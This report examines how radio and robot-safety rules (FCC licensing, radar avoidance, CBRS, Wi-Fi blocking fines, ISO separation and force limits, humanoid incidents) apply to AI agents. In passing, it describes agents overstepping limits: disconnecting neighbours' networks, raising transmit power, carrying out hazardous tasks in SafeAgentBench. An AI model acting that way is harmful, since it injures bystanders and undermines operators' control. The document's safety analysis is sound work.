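The permission a company relies on determines what its agent may transmit. The easiest case is a test fully contained by an anechoic chamber (a room lined with radio-absorbing material) or a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure), for which the FCC requires no experimental licence. But the 60 dB test box described earlier leaks enough of a 20 dBm Wi-Fi signal for a laptop one metre away to decode it, so a company relying on this exception should measure its enclosure's leakage before testing.

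Part 15 is of limited use for transmitting in the open. It generally requires the FCC to certify a transmitter's design, and a bare software-defined radio sold as laboratory equipment usually has no certification. The narrow exceptions include one for up to five home-built devices for personal use, which would not cover a company's product test. The general limit for unlicensed signals is also very low. Above 960 MHz it is 500 microvolts per metre at three metres, or an EIRP of about 75 billionths of a watt. In open air, a Wi-Fi signal of that strength falls to the −82 dBm minimum about one metre from the antenna.

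A certified Wi-Fi adapter can transmit at far higher power, because the FCC has approved the design for specific bands. If the agent only needs to send ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, the company should give it a certified adapter instead of a software-defined radio. The adapter's firmware then keeps the power and frequency within the approved range whatever the agent requests.

An amateur radio license is the wrong permission for this office because eCFR's *Amateur Radio Service* prohibits transmissions on behalf of an employer, apart from a few exceptions such as emergency drills and classroom teaching. An employee could still run an agent at home as a hobby, but the station must have a control operator, a licensed person who is responsible for its transmissions. If the control operator and the station's licensee are different people, they are equally responsible.

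The control operator may run the station remotely but must stay at a control point, the place from which a person controls it. The exception is automatic control, in which devices and procedures keep the station compliant with nobody at the control point. That describes an unattended agent fairly well, but the FCC allows automatic control only in certain cases. Repeaters and some beacons qualify, and an ordinary station may send text or data this way on the amateur bands from 50 MHz upwards and on a few short-wave segments. On most other frequencies, it may do so only to answer a station that a person controls, with a signal no wider than 500 Hz. None of these provisions covers an agent holding a spoken conversation, so RadioShaq's option to send voice replies without human approval seems to require a licensed person at the controls, ready to intervene.

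That leaves an experimental licence, which suits the office best. For a short project, the company can apply for a special temporary authorisation at least ten days ahead and, if approved, transmit for up to six months. The application must state the dates, location, equipment, frequencies and maximum radiated power. The power must be the minimum practical for the experiment, so an agent that raised the gain as a precaution could break the licence terms even if it disturbed no one.

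The experimental rules also require the licensee to keep control of the transmitter, including the ability to end transmissions if interference occurs. Only persons the licensee has authorised may operate the station. A licensee who learns of harmful interference to an established service must stop transmitting immediately, and may resume only after satisfying the FCC that the interference will not recur.

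Universities, research laboratories and radio manufacturers can obtain a broader "program" licence that covers many experiments. They must post each experiment's details on an FCC website ten days before it starts, so that other spectrum users can object. They must also name a "stop buzzer", a person who is available throughout the experiment and can end all transmissions immediately. A stop buzzer who has to type a request to the agent or log in to its host would struggle to act that quickly. A switch in the transmitter's power supply is faster, and it still works if the host crashes while the radio is transmitting.

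The amateur rules deal with that failure by requiring a station controlled over a remote link to have a means of limiting any transmission to three minutes if the link malfunctions. The FCC also treats silence as the safe state for 5 GHz and 6 GHz Wi-Fi devices, which must stop transmitting automatically after an operational failure or when they have nothing to send.

Whether a transmission is legal depends on the country as much as on permission. The agents that Shah and colleagues tested in Singapore had to transmit a one-milliwatt signal at 868 MHz. Most of Europe allows unlicensed transmission at that frequency at up to 25 milliwatts, although simple devices may transmit only 1% of the time, or 36 seconds in an hour. In the United States, the same frequency is in a band licensed for mobile radio networks, so an agent that learned radio from European examples could break US law with its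 first command.

### How Wi-Fi devices avoid radar

In some bands, regulators already rely on machines to limit other machines. The simplest arrangement, dynamic frequency selection, protects weather and military radars from 5 GHz Wi-Fi. eCFR's *Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure Devices* sets out how it works.

Before using a channel in the bands 5.25–5.35 or 5.47–5.725 GHz, a router must monitor it for 60 seconds. If it receives a radar signal above −64 dBm (−62 dBm for weaker routers), it must choose another channel. The router keeps monitoring the channel while using it. If a radar appears, the router may send ordinary traffic for at most another 200 milliseconds, followed by occasional control messages that move its clients to another channel. It must stop transmitting on the old channel within ten seconds and then stay off it for at least 30 minutes.

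The threshold works because a radio path weakens a signal equally in both directions. Suppose an airport weather radar transmits 250 kilowatts, or 84 dBm, and a router receives it at just under −64 dBm. The loss along the path, with the gain of the radar's antenna included, is then just over 148 dB. If the router transmits with an EIRP of 30 dBm, its signal reaches the radar's receiver at

30 − 148 = −118 dBm

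which is below the thermal noise in a one-megahertz channel, about −114 dBm. The router can use the channel without knowing where the radar is or who owns it.

The method protects weaker radars less. A one-kilowatt radar transmits only 60 dBm, so by the same calculation, the signal from a router that just fails to detect it could reach the radar at −94 dBm, well above the noise. The method can't protect a service that only receives, such as a radio telescope, because the router has no signal to detect.

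Radar detection works without an outside connection, but someone can switch it off. The rules require manufacturers to prevent that, and to stop users from running the transmitter outside its approved frequencies and power. Some outdoor equipment has still operated without working detection. Investigators repeatedly traced interference with the weather radar serving San Juan's airport to internet providers' transmitters. In 2019 the FCC proposed fining three providers in Puerto Rico $25,000 each.

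### Asking a database for permission

At 6 GHz, Wi-Fi shares spectrum with fixed microwave links that carry data for utilities, telephone companies and emergency services. Relying on routers to detect these links would work poorly, because each link sends a narrow beam towards its own receiver, and a router beside that receiver may not pick up the signal. The FCC instead requires the most powerful routers to get a list of permitted frequencies from an automated frequency coordination system, a database service run by an approved company.

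Each router reports its coordinates and their uncertainty, its antenna height, its serial number and its FCC identification number. The coordination system checks that the FCC has certified that model and looks up the licensed links nearby. It then estimates how strongly the router's signal would reach each microwave receiver. To meet the protection criterion, the interference should stay at least 6 dB below the receiver's own noise, which means no more than about a quarter of the noise power. Since a microwave dish receives mainly from one direction, the forbidden zone usually extends much farther in front of the dish than to the sides.

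The router receives a list of permitted frequencies with a maximum power for each, up to an EIRP of 36 dBm, and may transmit only within those limits. It must renew the list every day. If it fails to make contact one day, it may continue until 11:59 p.m. the next day and must then stop. A router that last made contact just after midnight on Monday could keep transmitting until late on Wednesday, almost three days later. That delay is tolerable because microwave towers do not move and new licences take time to put into use.

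The calculation can be wrong if the router's report is wrong. The rules require automatic geolocation for the coordinates but not for antenna height. If an installer, or an agent configuring the network, enters 3 metres for an antenna on a 30-metre roof, the system may approve a channel it should have refused.

Other 6 GHz devices need no daily permission, but they have to use less power or carry some other safeguard.

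| Type of 6 GHz device | Maximum EIRP | What protects the microwave links |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-power access point | 36 dBm (4 W) | Daily permission for its exact location |
| Indoor access point | 30 dBm (1 W) | The building's walls |
| Geofenced variable-power access point | 24 dBm (250 mW) | A map of forbidden zones |
| Very-low-power device | 14 dBm (25 mW) | Low power |

The rules for the indoor type use product design to support a legal limit. The device must run from a wired power supply and cannot have a battery or a weatherproof case, so using it outside is inconvenient as well as illegal. Its antenna must be permanently attached, so the operator cannot fit a stronger one.

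The geofenced type is new, under a rule that took effect on 27 April 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). An FCC order (2026) presents it as a way around the constraints on earlier low-power devices. A geofencing system calculates where devices may not transmit on each frequency and updates these zones at least once a day. Each access point determines its own location and avoids the frequencies prohibited there. This is a clear legal example of a physical boundary enforced by software, but it depends on the device having its correct location. A false satellite signal like the one that leaked in Portland could give the device the wrong location, unless it checks its position another way.

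### Making room for Navy radars

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service, or CBRS, is a US band at 3550–3700 MHz that companies use for private mobile networks. They share it with military radars, many on ships that come and go. A radar can appear on the horizon within an hour, so a daily update would be far too slow.

eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* divides the work between two systems. Sensors, most of them along the coast, detect military signals. A spectrum access system, which is a set of databases and planning software, assigns every base station its frequency. When a sensor reports a military signal, the access system has 300 seconds to confirm that it has suspended the affected base stations or moved them to a free frequency. The military operator doesn't have to identify the ship or ask for the channel.

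The Software Defined Radio Forum's *Signaling Protocols and Procedures for Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS)* (2016) describes how base stations communicate with the access system. Each station regularly sends a short "heartbeat" message, and each reply extends its permission to transmit until a stated time. If the replies stop, the permission expires and the station has 60 seconds to stop transmitting. This works well when a connection is lost, because the station needs recent approval to continue, not an order to stop. An operator could apply the same design to an agent by using a transmitter that switches off unless a separate controller keeps renewing its permission.

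The access system also limits the combined effect of many transmitters, which most radio rules do not. To protect certain satellite ground stations, it has to keep the combined signal from all CBRS base stations within 150 kilometres below −129 dBm per megahertz at the receiver. Ten networks that each contributed −135 dBm would meet that limit individually, but together they would reach −125 dBm, which is above it. Part 15 sets limits for one device at a time. If a company gives 20 agents a certified transmitter each, together they can transmit 20 times the power of one device (13 dB more) without any device exceeding its limit.

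### Fines for blocking Wi-Fi

The FCC's Wi-Fi blocking cases are the closest precedent for an agent that disconnects strangers. In October 2014, Marriott agreed to pay $600,000 after the FCC investigated its Gaylord Opryland hotel in Nashville. Staff had used a Wi-Fi monitoring system to send deauthentication messages to guests' personal hotspots in the conference area. At the time, the hotel charged exhibitors and others between $250 and $1,000 per device to use its own network.

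In August 2015, Smart City, which ran Wi-Fi at convention centres in several US cities, agreed to pay $750,000. Its equipment had automatically disconnected visitors who used their own hotspots instead of paying $80 a day for the company's service.

Three months later the FCC proposed a fine of $718,000 against M.C. Dean, the Wi-Fi provider at the Baltimore Convention Center. Its system had an "auto block" mode that blocked unfamiliar hotspots without anyone choosing the targets. According to the FCC, it also appeared to have blocked networks outside the building, including some in passing vehicles. The FCC treated M.C. Dean as responsible for each disconnection, even though the company had only turned on a setting. An operator who tells an agent to "secure the office network" should expect similar treatment if the agent disconnects the Wi-Fi at the café downstairs.

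The legal basis for these cases is somewhat uncertain. Marriott and Smart City settled, so no court ruled on their conduct. Two of the FCC's five commissioners dissented in the M.C. Dean case. They disputed whether the agency had properly established that section 333 protects Wi-Fi, since unlicensed devices must accept interference. The majority answered that the duty to accept interference does not give anyone else a right to cause it deliberately. The majority's reading seems better, because section 333 protects "authorized" stations as well as licensed ones, but a court could disagree.

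Good intentions are a weak defence for an operator who breaks the rules. The Communications Act defines a wilful act as a conscious and deliberate one, whether or not the person meant to break the law. In 2022 the FCC proposed a $34,000 fine against Jason Frawley, an amateur operator in Idaho who had transmitted on a government frequency while the US Forest Service was directing aircraft over a wildfire. Frawley was telling firefighters about hazards near a radio site. An agent could make the same mistake by trying to help on a channel it had no permission to use.

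The definition is harder to apply to an agent. If an employee tells an agent to disconnect a particular device, the act is plainly deliberate. If the employee asks for a general security test and the agent chooses the neighbour's network by mistake, the company can argue that nobody there consciously chose to interfere. The company would still struggle to defend itself under the other rules, because neither the ban on transmitting without permission nor the duty to stop harmful interference depends on intent.

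Fines for individuals tend to be much smaller than those for companies. The FCC's *Amateur* page lists a $25,000 fine for malicious interference and a proposed fine of $24,000. In 2016, the FCC imposed a $34.9 million fine on C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese company that had sold jammers to US customers online.

### Rules in Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 applies to products entering the market, while national authorities license the use of spectrum. Every radio product must use the spectrum effectively and avoid harmful interference. Because software can change a radio's behaviour after sale, Article 3(3)(i) would require equipment to accept new software only once somebody has demonstrated that the hardware and software comply together.

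An agent that writes its own radio code and loads it a minute later could hardly meet that condition. But the article applies only to categories of equipment that the European Commission names in further legislation, and the Commission does not appear to have named any for this purpose. The directive's cybersecurity requirements, by contrast, have applied since 1 August 2025. They require internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks, and some products must also protect privacy and guard against fraud. These requirements make a radio harder to hijack, but they place no new limit on what its owner's agent may transmit.

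Some of the hesitation over Article 3(3)(i) comes from the risk that a manufacturer could comply by locking a router against all outside software, including open-source replacements that fix security flaws after the manufacturer has stopped doing so. Supporters of open software have raised this objection in both Europe and the United States. A better design locks only the firmware that controls the radio.

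In the United Kingdom, section 8 of the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it unlawful to install or use radio apparatus without a licence unless the regulator, Ofcom, has exempted it. Ofcom must exempt equipment that is unlikely to cause undue interference, so British households need no licence for Wi-Fi. Deliberate interference is a separate offence under section 68, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A British company in the position of the US office would probably apply to Ofcom for an innovation and trial licence, which would neither allow it to interfere with other users nor protect it from their interference.

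### What the rules leave open

As of early December 2026, no spectrum regulator appears to have issued a rule or formal guidance on transmitters operated by AI agents. In *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2023), the then FCC chair expressed more hope than pessimism about AI, but the statement accompanied an inquiry into how to measure spectrum use, not into who is responsible for an agent. Recent changes to the amateur rules have mostly been minor. *FCC Announces Intent to Delete Minor Part 97 Provisions*, from the US amateur radio association ARRL, describes deletions on matters such as amplifiers bought before 1978 and the replacement of paper licences.

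Existing rules already apply to whoever runs the agent, so the lack of special ones is probably not that serious. Equipment that escapes certification is a bigger problem. The HackRF One, a popular open-source software-defined radio, can transmit anywhere from 1 MHz to 6 GHz. Its makers sell it as test equipment and leave the buyer responsible for using it legally. At three milliwatts, near the low end of its output around the main GPS frequency, it transmits about 50 million times the power needed to match real satellite signals ten metres away. Such a radio has no built-in equivalent of radar detection or a frequency database, so an operator who wants those protections has to add them outside the agent's control.

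Lawmakers could require locked limits on every software-defined radio, but researchers need equipment that can operate outside the approved bands, and anyone determined to transmit illegally could build a radio from parts. A narrower rule would require locks only on radios that operators connect to agents, but it would be hard to enforce because the connection may be just a USB cable.

Fines also come long after the harm. The FCC received the complaint about the Nashville hotel in March 2013 and announced the settlement 19 months later. The GPS interference in Denver lasted about 33 hours, even though it was an emergency. Deterrence works best on companies that expect the regulator to trace the signal to them. Call sign rules make tracing a little easier. Amateur stations must identify themselves at least every ten minutes, and many experimental stations every 30, so a neighbour with a suitable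 receiver can find out whom to call. Software-defined radios don't transmit a call sign unless someone programs them to.

Legal power limits also vary widely between countries, and the higher ones give neighbours little protection. US rules allow an ordinary 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi device an EIRP of up to 4 watts (36 dBm), compared with 100 milliwatts (20 dBm) in the European Union and the United Kingdom. In open air, going from 20 to 36 dBm extends the distance at which other Wi-Fi devices must treat the channel as busy from about 1.2 kilometres to nearly 8. An agent that runs a continuous speed test at the higher power could slow every network on the floor until the test ends, and the FCC would have little reason to intervene. The operator should therefore set an agent's power according to the distance to the nearest neighbour rather than default to the legal maximum.

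## Robots near people: separation distances and force limits

A radio operator can protect neighbours by lowering the power or adding shielding. The operator of a moving machine also has to know how long it takes to stop, because a person may walk towards it while it brakes. Factory engineers have developed precise methods for this problem over decades, but AI agents are starting to direct robots in places where nobody has applied those methods.

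### The robot dog and the other team's table

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in August 2025 in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, had a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. The company split them at random into two teams and let only one use Claude. That team, using a program largely written by Claude, told its robot to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team was at a table less than five metres away, still trying to connect to its own robot. The first team's robot came towards them, and the event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hit anything.

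Anthropic blames a human arithmetic error. That seems fair, but the command also set a speed and a duration without any condition about people, so the robot would have carried it out the same way in an empty car park. The robot had a video camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, but neither stopped it.

Ten months later, Claude could do most of the programming without the team. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) connected Claude Opus 4.7 to the robot and ran three trials. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete four tasks that had taken 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. It still could not fetch the ball on its own, because although it could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, it had too little control to bring it back.

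A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Approval would prevent a repeat of the August mistake only if the approver multiplied the speed by the duration and compared the result with the distance to the table. That is a lot to expect at this pace, since users rarely refuse approval requests.

### How factories keep robots and people apart

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, used to cover robots that share space with workers. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved that specification's content into Part 2.

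The oldest way to protect people from a robot is a fenced cell. The fence stands beyond the robot's reach, and an interlock on the gate stops the robot when someone opens it. While the gate is closed, the robot can move as fast and as forcefully as the work requires. *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) adds four methods for work without a fence.

| Method | What happens when a person comes near | How an agent's work could undermine it |
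|---|---|---|
| Fenced cell | Opening the gate stops the robot | Throwing an object over the fence |
| Monitored stop | The robot halts and restarts after the person leaves | Setting down a load that blocks the sensor's view |
| Hand guiding | The person moves the robot by hand at limited speed | Changing the tool before the person takes hold |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot slows, then stops if the gap becomes too small | Carrying a long object that extends its reach |
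| Power and force limiting | The robot may touch the person, but only gently | Picking up something sharp or hot |

Installers often combine these methods. *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide to robots that work beside people, gives the example of a robot that limits its force during production and switches to a monitored stop for maintenance.

In each case the protection is separate from the program that tells the robot what to make. A safety controller reads the gate switch or the distance sensor and can stop the motors regardless of the program's commands. Engineers grade these safety functions by how rarely they fail. Factory robots have commonly needed "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. IBF Solutions notes that the 2025 edition usually allows the lower level b for a new class of very weak robots. Nobody has comparable evidence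 for a language model's judgement, so an agent should direct the work and leave the safety functions to the controller.

That division works only if the agent cannot change the controller's settings. The Robot Report lists cybersecurity that affects the safety of industrial robots among the additions to the 2025 edition. Securing the controller helps, but its settings may still be based on outdated assumptions. An engineer assesses the risk of a particular robot doing a particular job with a particular tool. An agent can choose a new job in seconds, and the assessment may not cover it.

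### The separation formula

Speed and separation monitoring depends on the protective separation distance, the smallest gap between robot and person that still lets the robot stop before contact. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it as

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the speed at which the person approaches and *v*ᵣ is the speed of the robot. *T*ᵣ is the reaction time between the person coming too close and the brakes acting, and *T*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. *B* is the distance the robot covers while braking. *C* is the distance a hand or body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Z* combines the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

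Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual figure for an adult, while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to stop.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) | 0.96 m |
| The robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
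| The robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.5 | 0.25 m |
| Sensing and position error | Assumed | 0.30 m |
| **Total** | | **1.61 m** |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the required separation distance. Slowing the robot still helps, because a slower robot stops sooner. If it moved at half the speed and needed half the time to stop, the distance would fall to just under a metre. Many systems therefore slow the robot as somebody approaches and stop it only if the person comes closer still.

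These values give a fairly short separation distance. The braking figure assumes that the robot slows down evenly, and the example sets *C* to zero. For a laser scanner that covers a horizontal plane near the floor, *C* is usually at least 0.85 metres to allow for someone leaning over the beam, which brings the total to about 2.5 metres. The walking speed does not cover people who run, jump or fall. For a child running at 3 metres per second, the original example, with *C* at zero, gives 2.45 metres instead of 1.6.

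With these values, a monitor on the Project Fetch robot would have braked it when it was 1.6 metres from the nearest person at the table. The robot would have stopped about 1.25 metres away if nobody moved, and the team would have lost a few seconds to the mistake in the command. The robot would have needed about 6.6 metres of clear floor to walk the full five metres without the monitor stopping it.

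An AI model should not do the monitoring itself, because it would respond too slowly. If the robot sent camera images to a model and waited three seconds for an instruction to stop, the person could cover 4.8 metres and the robot 3 metres before the robot began to brake. The same formula adds the distance both cover during braking and the measurement error, so the required gap would be about 9.2 metres, which is longer than most rooms. Detection and braking therefore have to run on or beside the robot, where a speed-limiting filter can also override the agent's commands.

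### How hard a robot may touch someone

Under power and force limiting, the robot may bump into a worker or press against them as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for the part of the body it touches. The 2016 specification sets separate limits for a brief impact, after which the person can recoil, and for clamping, in which the robot traps the person against something. For most of the body, the limits for a brief impact are twice those for clamping.

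| Part of the body | Force limit when clamped | Force limit for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No impact allowed |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No impact allowed |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

A newton (N) is about the weight of a 100-gram object, so 110 newtons is about the weight of 11 kilograms. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body as a spring that the robot compresses. The peak force in a collision is then

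*F* = *v*√(*μk*)

where *v* is the speed of the collision and *k* is the stiffness of that part of the body. The quantity *μ* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part, and the lighter of the two has more influence on it. For an adult's chest, the specification assumes a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms must then move no faster than about 0.63 metres per second to keep an impact below 280 newtons. The same arm could hit a free hand at about 1.4 metres per second, because the hand weighs much less and moves away.

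Pressure needs its own limit, because a small point concentrates the force. Pressing on the abdomen with 110 newtons is acceptable through a padded surface of several square centimetres. If the robot holds a screwdriver whose tip covers a tenth of a square centimetre, the same force produces a pressure of 1,100 newtons per square centimetre, almost eight times the limit. A force-limited robot can become dangerous when an agent tells it to pick up a different tool, even if its safety settings stay the same.

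The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. The limits are set roughly where pain begins, which leaves some margin before injury. The study included no children, whose bones and organs are still developing, so nobody knows how large that margin is for them.

Children's height makes the problem worse, because a five-year-old is about 1.1 metres tall, with a face roughly level with an adult's abdomen. An engineer who expects only adults may design for an impact of up to 220 newtons at that height, but the specification allows no impact to the face. A child's lighter body gives way more easily, which lowers the peak force of a collision but makes a fall more likely.

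### Humanoid robots in front of an audience

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden, in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the stomach. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly), reports that it hit him with a spinning kick while many children watched from close by with no rigid barrier in front of them. TVB News's *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that he was not seriously hurt and that his parents went to the police.

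A person was probably controlling the robot, and nothing suggests that an AI agent commanded the kick. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from a Russian state broadcaster, reports that, according to the parents, staff were operating the robot and it was not autonomous. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies it as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and says the exact cause was not established. The TechRadar column *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* says show robots of this kind usually combine remote control with ready-made moves. If this one did, a staff member may have chosen the kick while the robot's software moved the leg.

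A G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms), and its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, according to Futurism. With the foot 0.6 metres from the hip, that torque can push steadily with about 170 newtons, well above the clamping limit for an adult's abdomen. A kick does more harm because the leg is already moving. If we guess that the leg has an effective mass of 3 kilograms and the foot moves at 3 metres per second, the formula gives about 500 newtons for an adult, more than twice the limit for a brief impact. A martial arts kick could well be faster.

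A worse injury occurred earlier, on 12 November 2025, when a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during her kindergarten's visit to a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. She lost four baby teeth, two of them later during treatment, according to *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from the Chinese news service Ziniu News (紫牛新闻). Her mother, who watched the museum's recordings, said the robot took two steps forward and spun with its leg raised while the girl stood still. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal. The company running the shows later settled with the family, and the robot still performs there, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), from the newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报).

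Software seems to have played a larger part in two other cases. In February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked down an elderly spectator, who was bruised. A month later, a robot dancing in a mall in Shaanxi province hit a child in the face with its arm. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, says that the robot did not detect the child and continued its routine.

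The separation formula cannot give a safe distance for a robot that does not detect people, because such a robot may never react to them. The operator needs a fixed barrier beyond the farthest point the robot's limbs can reach during the routine, including any steps towards the audience. Tape may be enough to keep spectators back from a robot that reliably stays in place, but the robot in Chengdu needed a barrier strong enough to hold it. Drone operators have a similar problem because they must keep an aircraft inside a volume of air with no physical barrier around it.

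China News Weekly interviewed a manager who runs robot shows at an amusement park, which requires a trained operator and a safety attendant at every performance and bans large, fast movements near children. But the industry has no common standard for these precautions, and nobody has settled how far away spectators should stand or whether operators need a licence. The magazine also cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026.

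Replacing the human operator with an agent would not solve this. If a robot has "roundhouse kick" as a ready-made command, an agent can call it as easily as "wave", and neither command specifies how much room the movement needs. Manufacturers could help by publishing the space each move requires and programming the robot not to perform a move when its sensors detect someone inside that space.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

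Cutting the power to an ordinary industrial arm is usually safe. Electricity holds its spring-loaded brakes off the joints, so the arm locks when the supply fails. A humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls, even if its joints lock.

A 32-kilogram robot about 1.3 metres tall releases roughly 200 joules when it topples. If it stayed rigid as it fell, its head would be moving at about 6 metres per second when it hit the floor. By comparison, the force limit for a brief impact on an adult's abdomen corresponds to about 2.4 joules. The falling robot could badly hurt a small child, even though it would not transfer all of its energy to a person underneath and would land more softly if its joints were limp and it folded at the knees.

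Electrical safety standards distinguish three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. For a standing humanoid, the best choice is usually a category 1 stop, in which the robot crouches or sits down under control and then switches off. This requires a charged battery, a working computer and a working balance controller.

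Sometimes the balance controller itself fails. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), also a machine-written summary, describes a test in China in which a larger Unitree humanoid moved violently and knocked over the computer controlling it. The summary attributes the movements to poorly tuned software trying to rebalance the robot, and says that only a complete power shutdown stopped them. Futurism describes a G1 that lost its balance at a show, thrashed on the ground and hit a man hard enough to make his nose bleed. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped and kept kicking.

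Cutting the power is right once a robot is thrashing on the floor, because it can't fall any further. The safe state therefore depends on the robot's posture, and a single emergency stop button may trigger the wrong response. The fleet-wide stop in Strands Robots raises the same issue, since a stop that is safe for an arm could drop a humanoid onto someone. The floor around a balancing robot also has to be clear for the length of its body, in case a controlled stop fails. Adding that length, 1.3 metres, to the earlier 1.6 metres gives about 2.9 metres.

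The Project Fetch robot had four legs and a body close to the ground, so the organiser could take hold of it and switch it off without much risk. It would be unsafe to take hold of a falling humanoid in the same way.

### Standards that stop at the factory gate

Engineers have only recently begun to write an ISO standard for balancing robots. The original proposal, hosted by MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, explains why existing standards were not enough. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories.

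The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies were still commenting on. It normally has to pass a wider vote and a final approval before ISO can publish it.

The draft would not have covered the show in Urumqi even if it had been finished, because it applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, such as by remote control. ISO's working draft for other industrial mobile robots defines the workplace in the same way. According to ISO (2025), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 does not apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public.

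The new standard's exclusion for operators is harder to apply when an AI agent controls the robot. A humanoid that a factory worker steers with a handset would fall outside the standard. If an agent chose the route instead, no human would be controlling the robot's speed and direction, so the standard would probably apply. That seems right, but the final text should be explicit about it, because a company could argue that its agent counts as an operator.

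For robots in public places, the draft refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so a venue that buys a humanoid robot and a remote control may never consult them.

### Whether AI models recognise physical danger

Distance sensors and force limits cannot prevent every accident. A robot can stay well below its speed limit while it carries a pan of hot oil past a toddler or puts a cleaning product in a drinking cup. To avoid such accidents, the robot needs some understanding of the situation, which AI models might provide.

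*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a large set of test questions. The researchers started from hospital injury reports and photographs of real scenes, then used AI to generate dangerous variations. Models had to judge whether an action was desirable, and the researchers compared their answers with human judgements. The researchers also gave the models written rules of behaviour, called constitutions. Models agreed with people most often, 84.3% of the time, when they used rules that a model had generated and revised. Those rules worked better than rules written by people or no rules at all.

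A benchmark full of difficult cases is a poor measure of how often a robot would cause harm in ordinary use. Still, disagreement on roughly one question in six is far too much for a safety function that must fail less than once in a million hours.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, December 2024, revised 2025) tested how agents in a simulated home respond to dangerous requests. Some of its 750 tasks were harmless, and others involved hazards such as fire or electric shock. The most cautious of nine agent designs refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Changing the language model behind an agent made little difference.

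Newer models would probably do better on both tests. But a model can know that a kitchen knife is dangerous and still fail to notice that a robot is about to swing one into someone's arm, because noticing that depends on distances, speeds and what the camera can see. Neither test measured whether a robot would stop in time. A better test would combine the two, using a real or accurately simulated robot and people who move unpredictably, and would count how often the agent requests a movement that the safety controller has to stop. The operator could also use the results to see how much the agent was relying on the controller.

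An operator can use a model's judgement as an additional check by letting it refuse a task or slow the robot down. The model should not be able to raise a speed limit or turn off a sensor because it has classified the room as safe.

### What EU law will ask of machines that adapt

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Unlike the ISO standards, it is binding, and it covers factory machines as well as many sold for use around the public. It was adopted in 2023, before agents that write robot programs were common, but several of its requirements suit such agents well.

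The regulation has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. If that rule had covered the Project Fetch robot, its maker would have had to define where it could walk and prevent it from leaving that area, whatever commands a program sent. People must also be able to correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must record data about those decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

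Under the regulation, autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed area with guards or other protective devices, or carry sensors that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. Either measure would have been useful in Urumqi. If a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer cannot certify it without assessment by an independent body.

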